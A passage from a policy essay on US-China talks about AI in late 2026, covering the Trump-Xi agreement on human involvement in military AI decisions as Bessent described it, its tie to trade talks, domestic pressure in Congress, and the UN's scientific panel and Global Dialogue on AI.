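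Trump's remarks that week are hard to reconcile. He said that he and Xi both favored at least minimal safeguards, but when reporters asked what these might be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech site iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said both leaders wanted regulations. Yet he has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He may accept national rules and object only to international ones, though in September he had been reluctant to add any guardrails.

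Bessent reported the most specific result on 20 November, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he also described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule against launching a major military operation without human involvement. The broad version would cover a drone choosing its target, but the narrow one might not. No written statement from the summit includes the agreement, so none settles which version the two leaders agreed to.

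Even the narrow version would extend the understanding Biden and Xi reached in 2024, when they affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But a government can keep a person in the process without giving that person time to think. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure might come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless the rules defined which decisions belonged to people. The agreement would also be very hard to verify, since an inspector can't easily tell from looking at a weapon who will make the decisions in a war.

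Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the military understanding. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. These positions are consistent, since a government can limit how AI is used while racing to build it, but it is harder to combine that race with a slowdown of the kind Plan A recommends.

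The two governments set the next dialogue for 27 November, eight days after the summit, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether the meeting took place. Sisson had expected no major breakthrough from the November talks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic aim was for the two countries to discuss how each saw the risks and what it could do within its own system to reduce them.

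Officials prepared the meeting as part of the two countries' trade consultations, and Bessent and He were already meeting on trade. This link to trade gives the AI talks senior attention and a regular schedule. It also exposes them to trade disputes, because either government could cancel a round of AI talks to protest a tariff or a chip rule. At the time of the Shenzhen summit, the trade truce was due to end on 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 in Miami in mid-December.

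Domestic politics could also disturb the talks. William Yang, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, expected Democrats in the new Congress to press for stricter chip controls, which China would resent. Some Democrats want much more. Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence after Alexandr Wang, one of the three men behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and now Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November that people might lose control of superintelligence. Her proposed limits would bind American companies whatever China did, so supporters would soon need the kind of agreement that the administration has ruled out.

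### The UN bodies, and what states have pooled

The United Nations bodies on AI have wider membership and even less authority. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The panel assesses and reports on evidence but does not tell governments what to do. The Assembly planned for the Global Dialogue to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military uses of AI, so the understanding that Bessent described falls outside their remit.

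The panel could still be useful to a later coalition. Governments that disagree about the danger of losing control of AI will also disagree about how much restraint is worth, and a shared assessment might narrow that gap. But the United States voted against the panel's membership, so the assessment is less likely to have this effect there, where it would matter most. China has proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization, so governments that want a global forum also have to choose which one to support.

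By late November, states had pooled some expert assessment through the UN, and the United States and China had agreed to share a little information with each other. Neither country had given up any control over the development, deployment or sale of AI, or over the chips it runs on. Washington had restricted foreign access to American models by its own order and could lift such restrictions the same way. If it decided to sell an advanced system to one of China's rivals, Beijing could complain through the dialogue but would have no vote on the sale.
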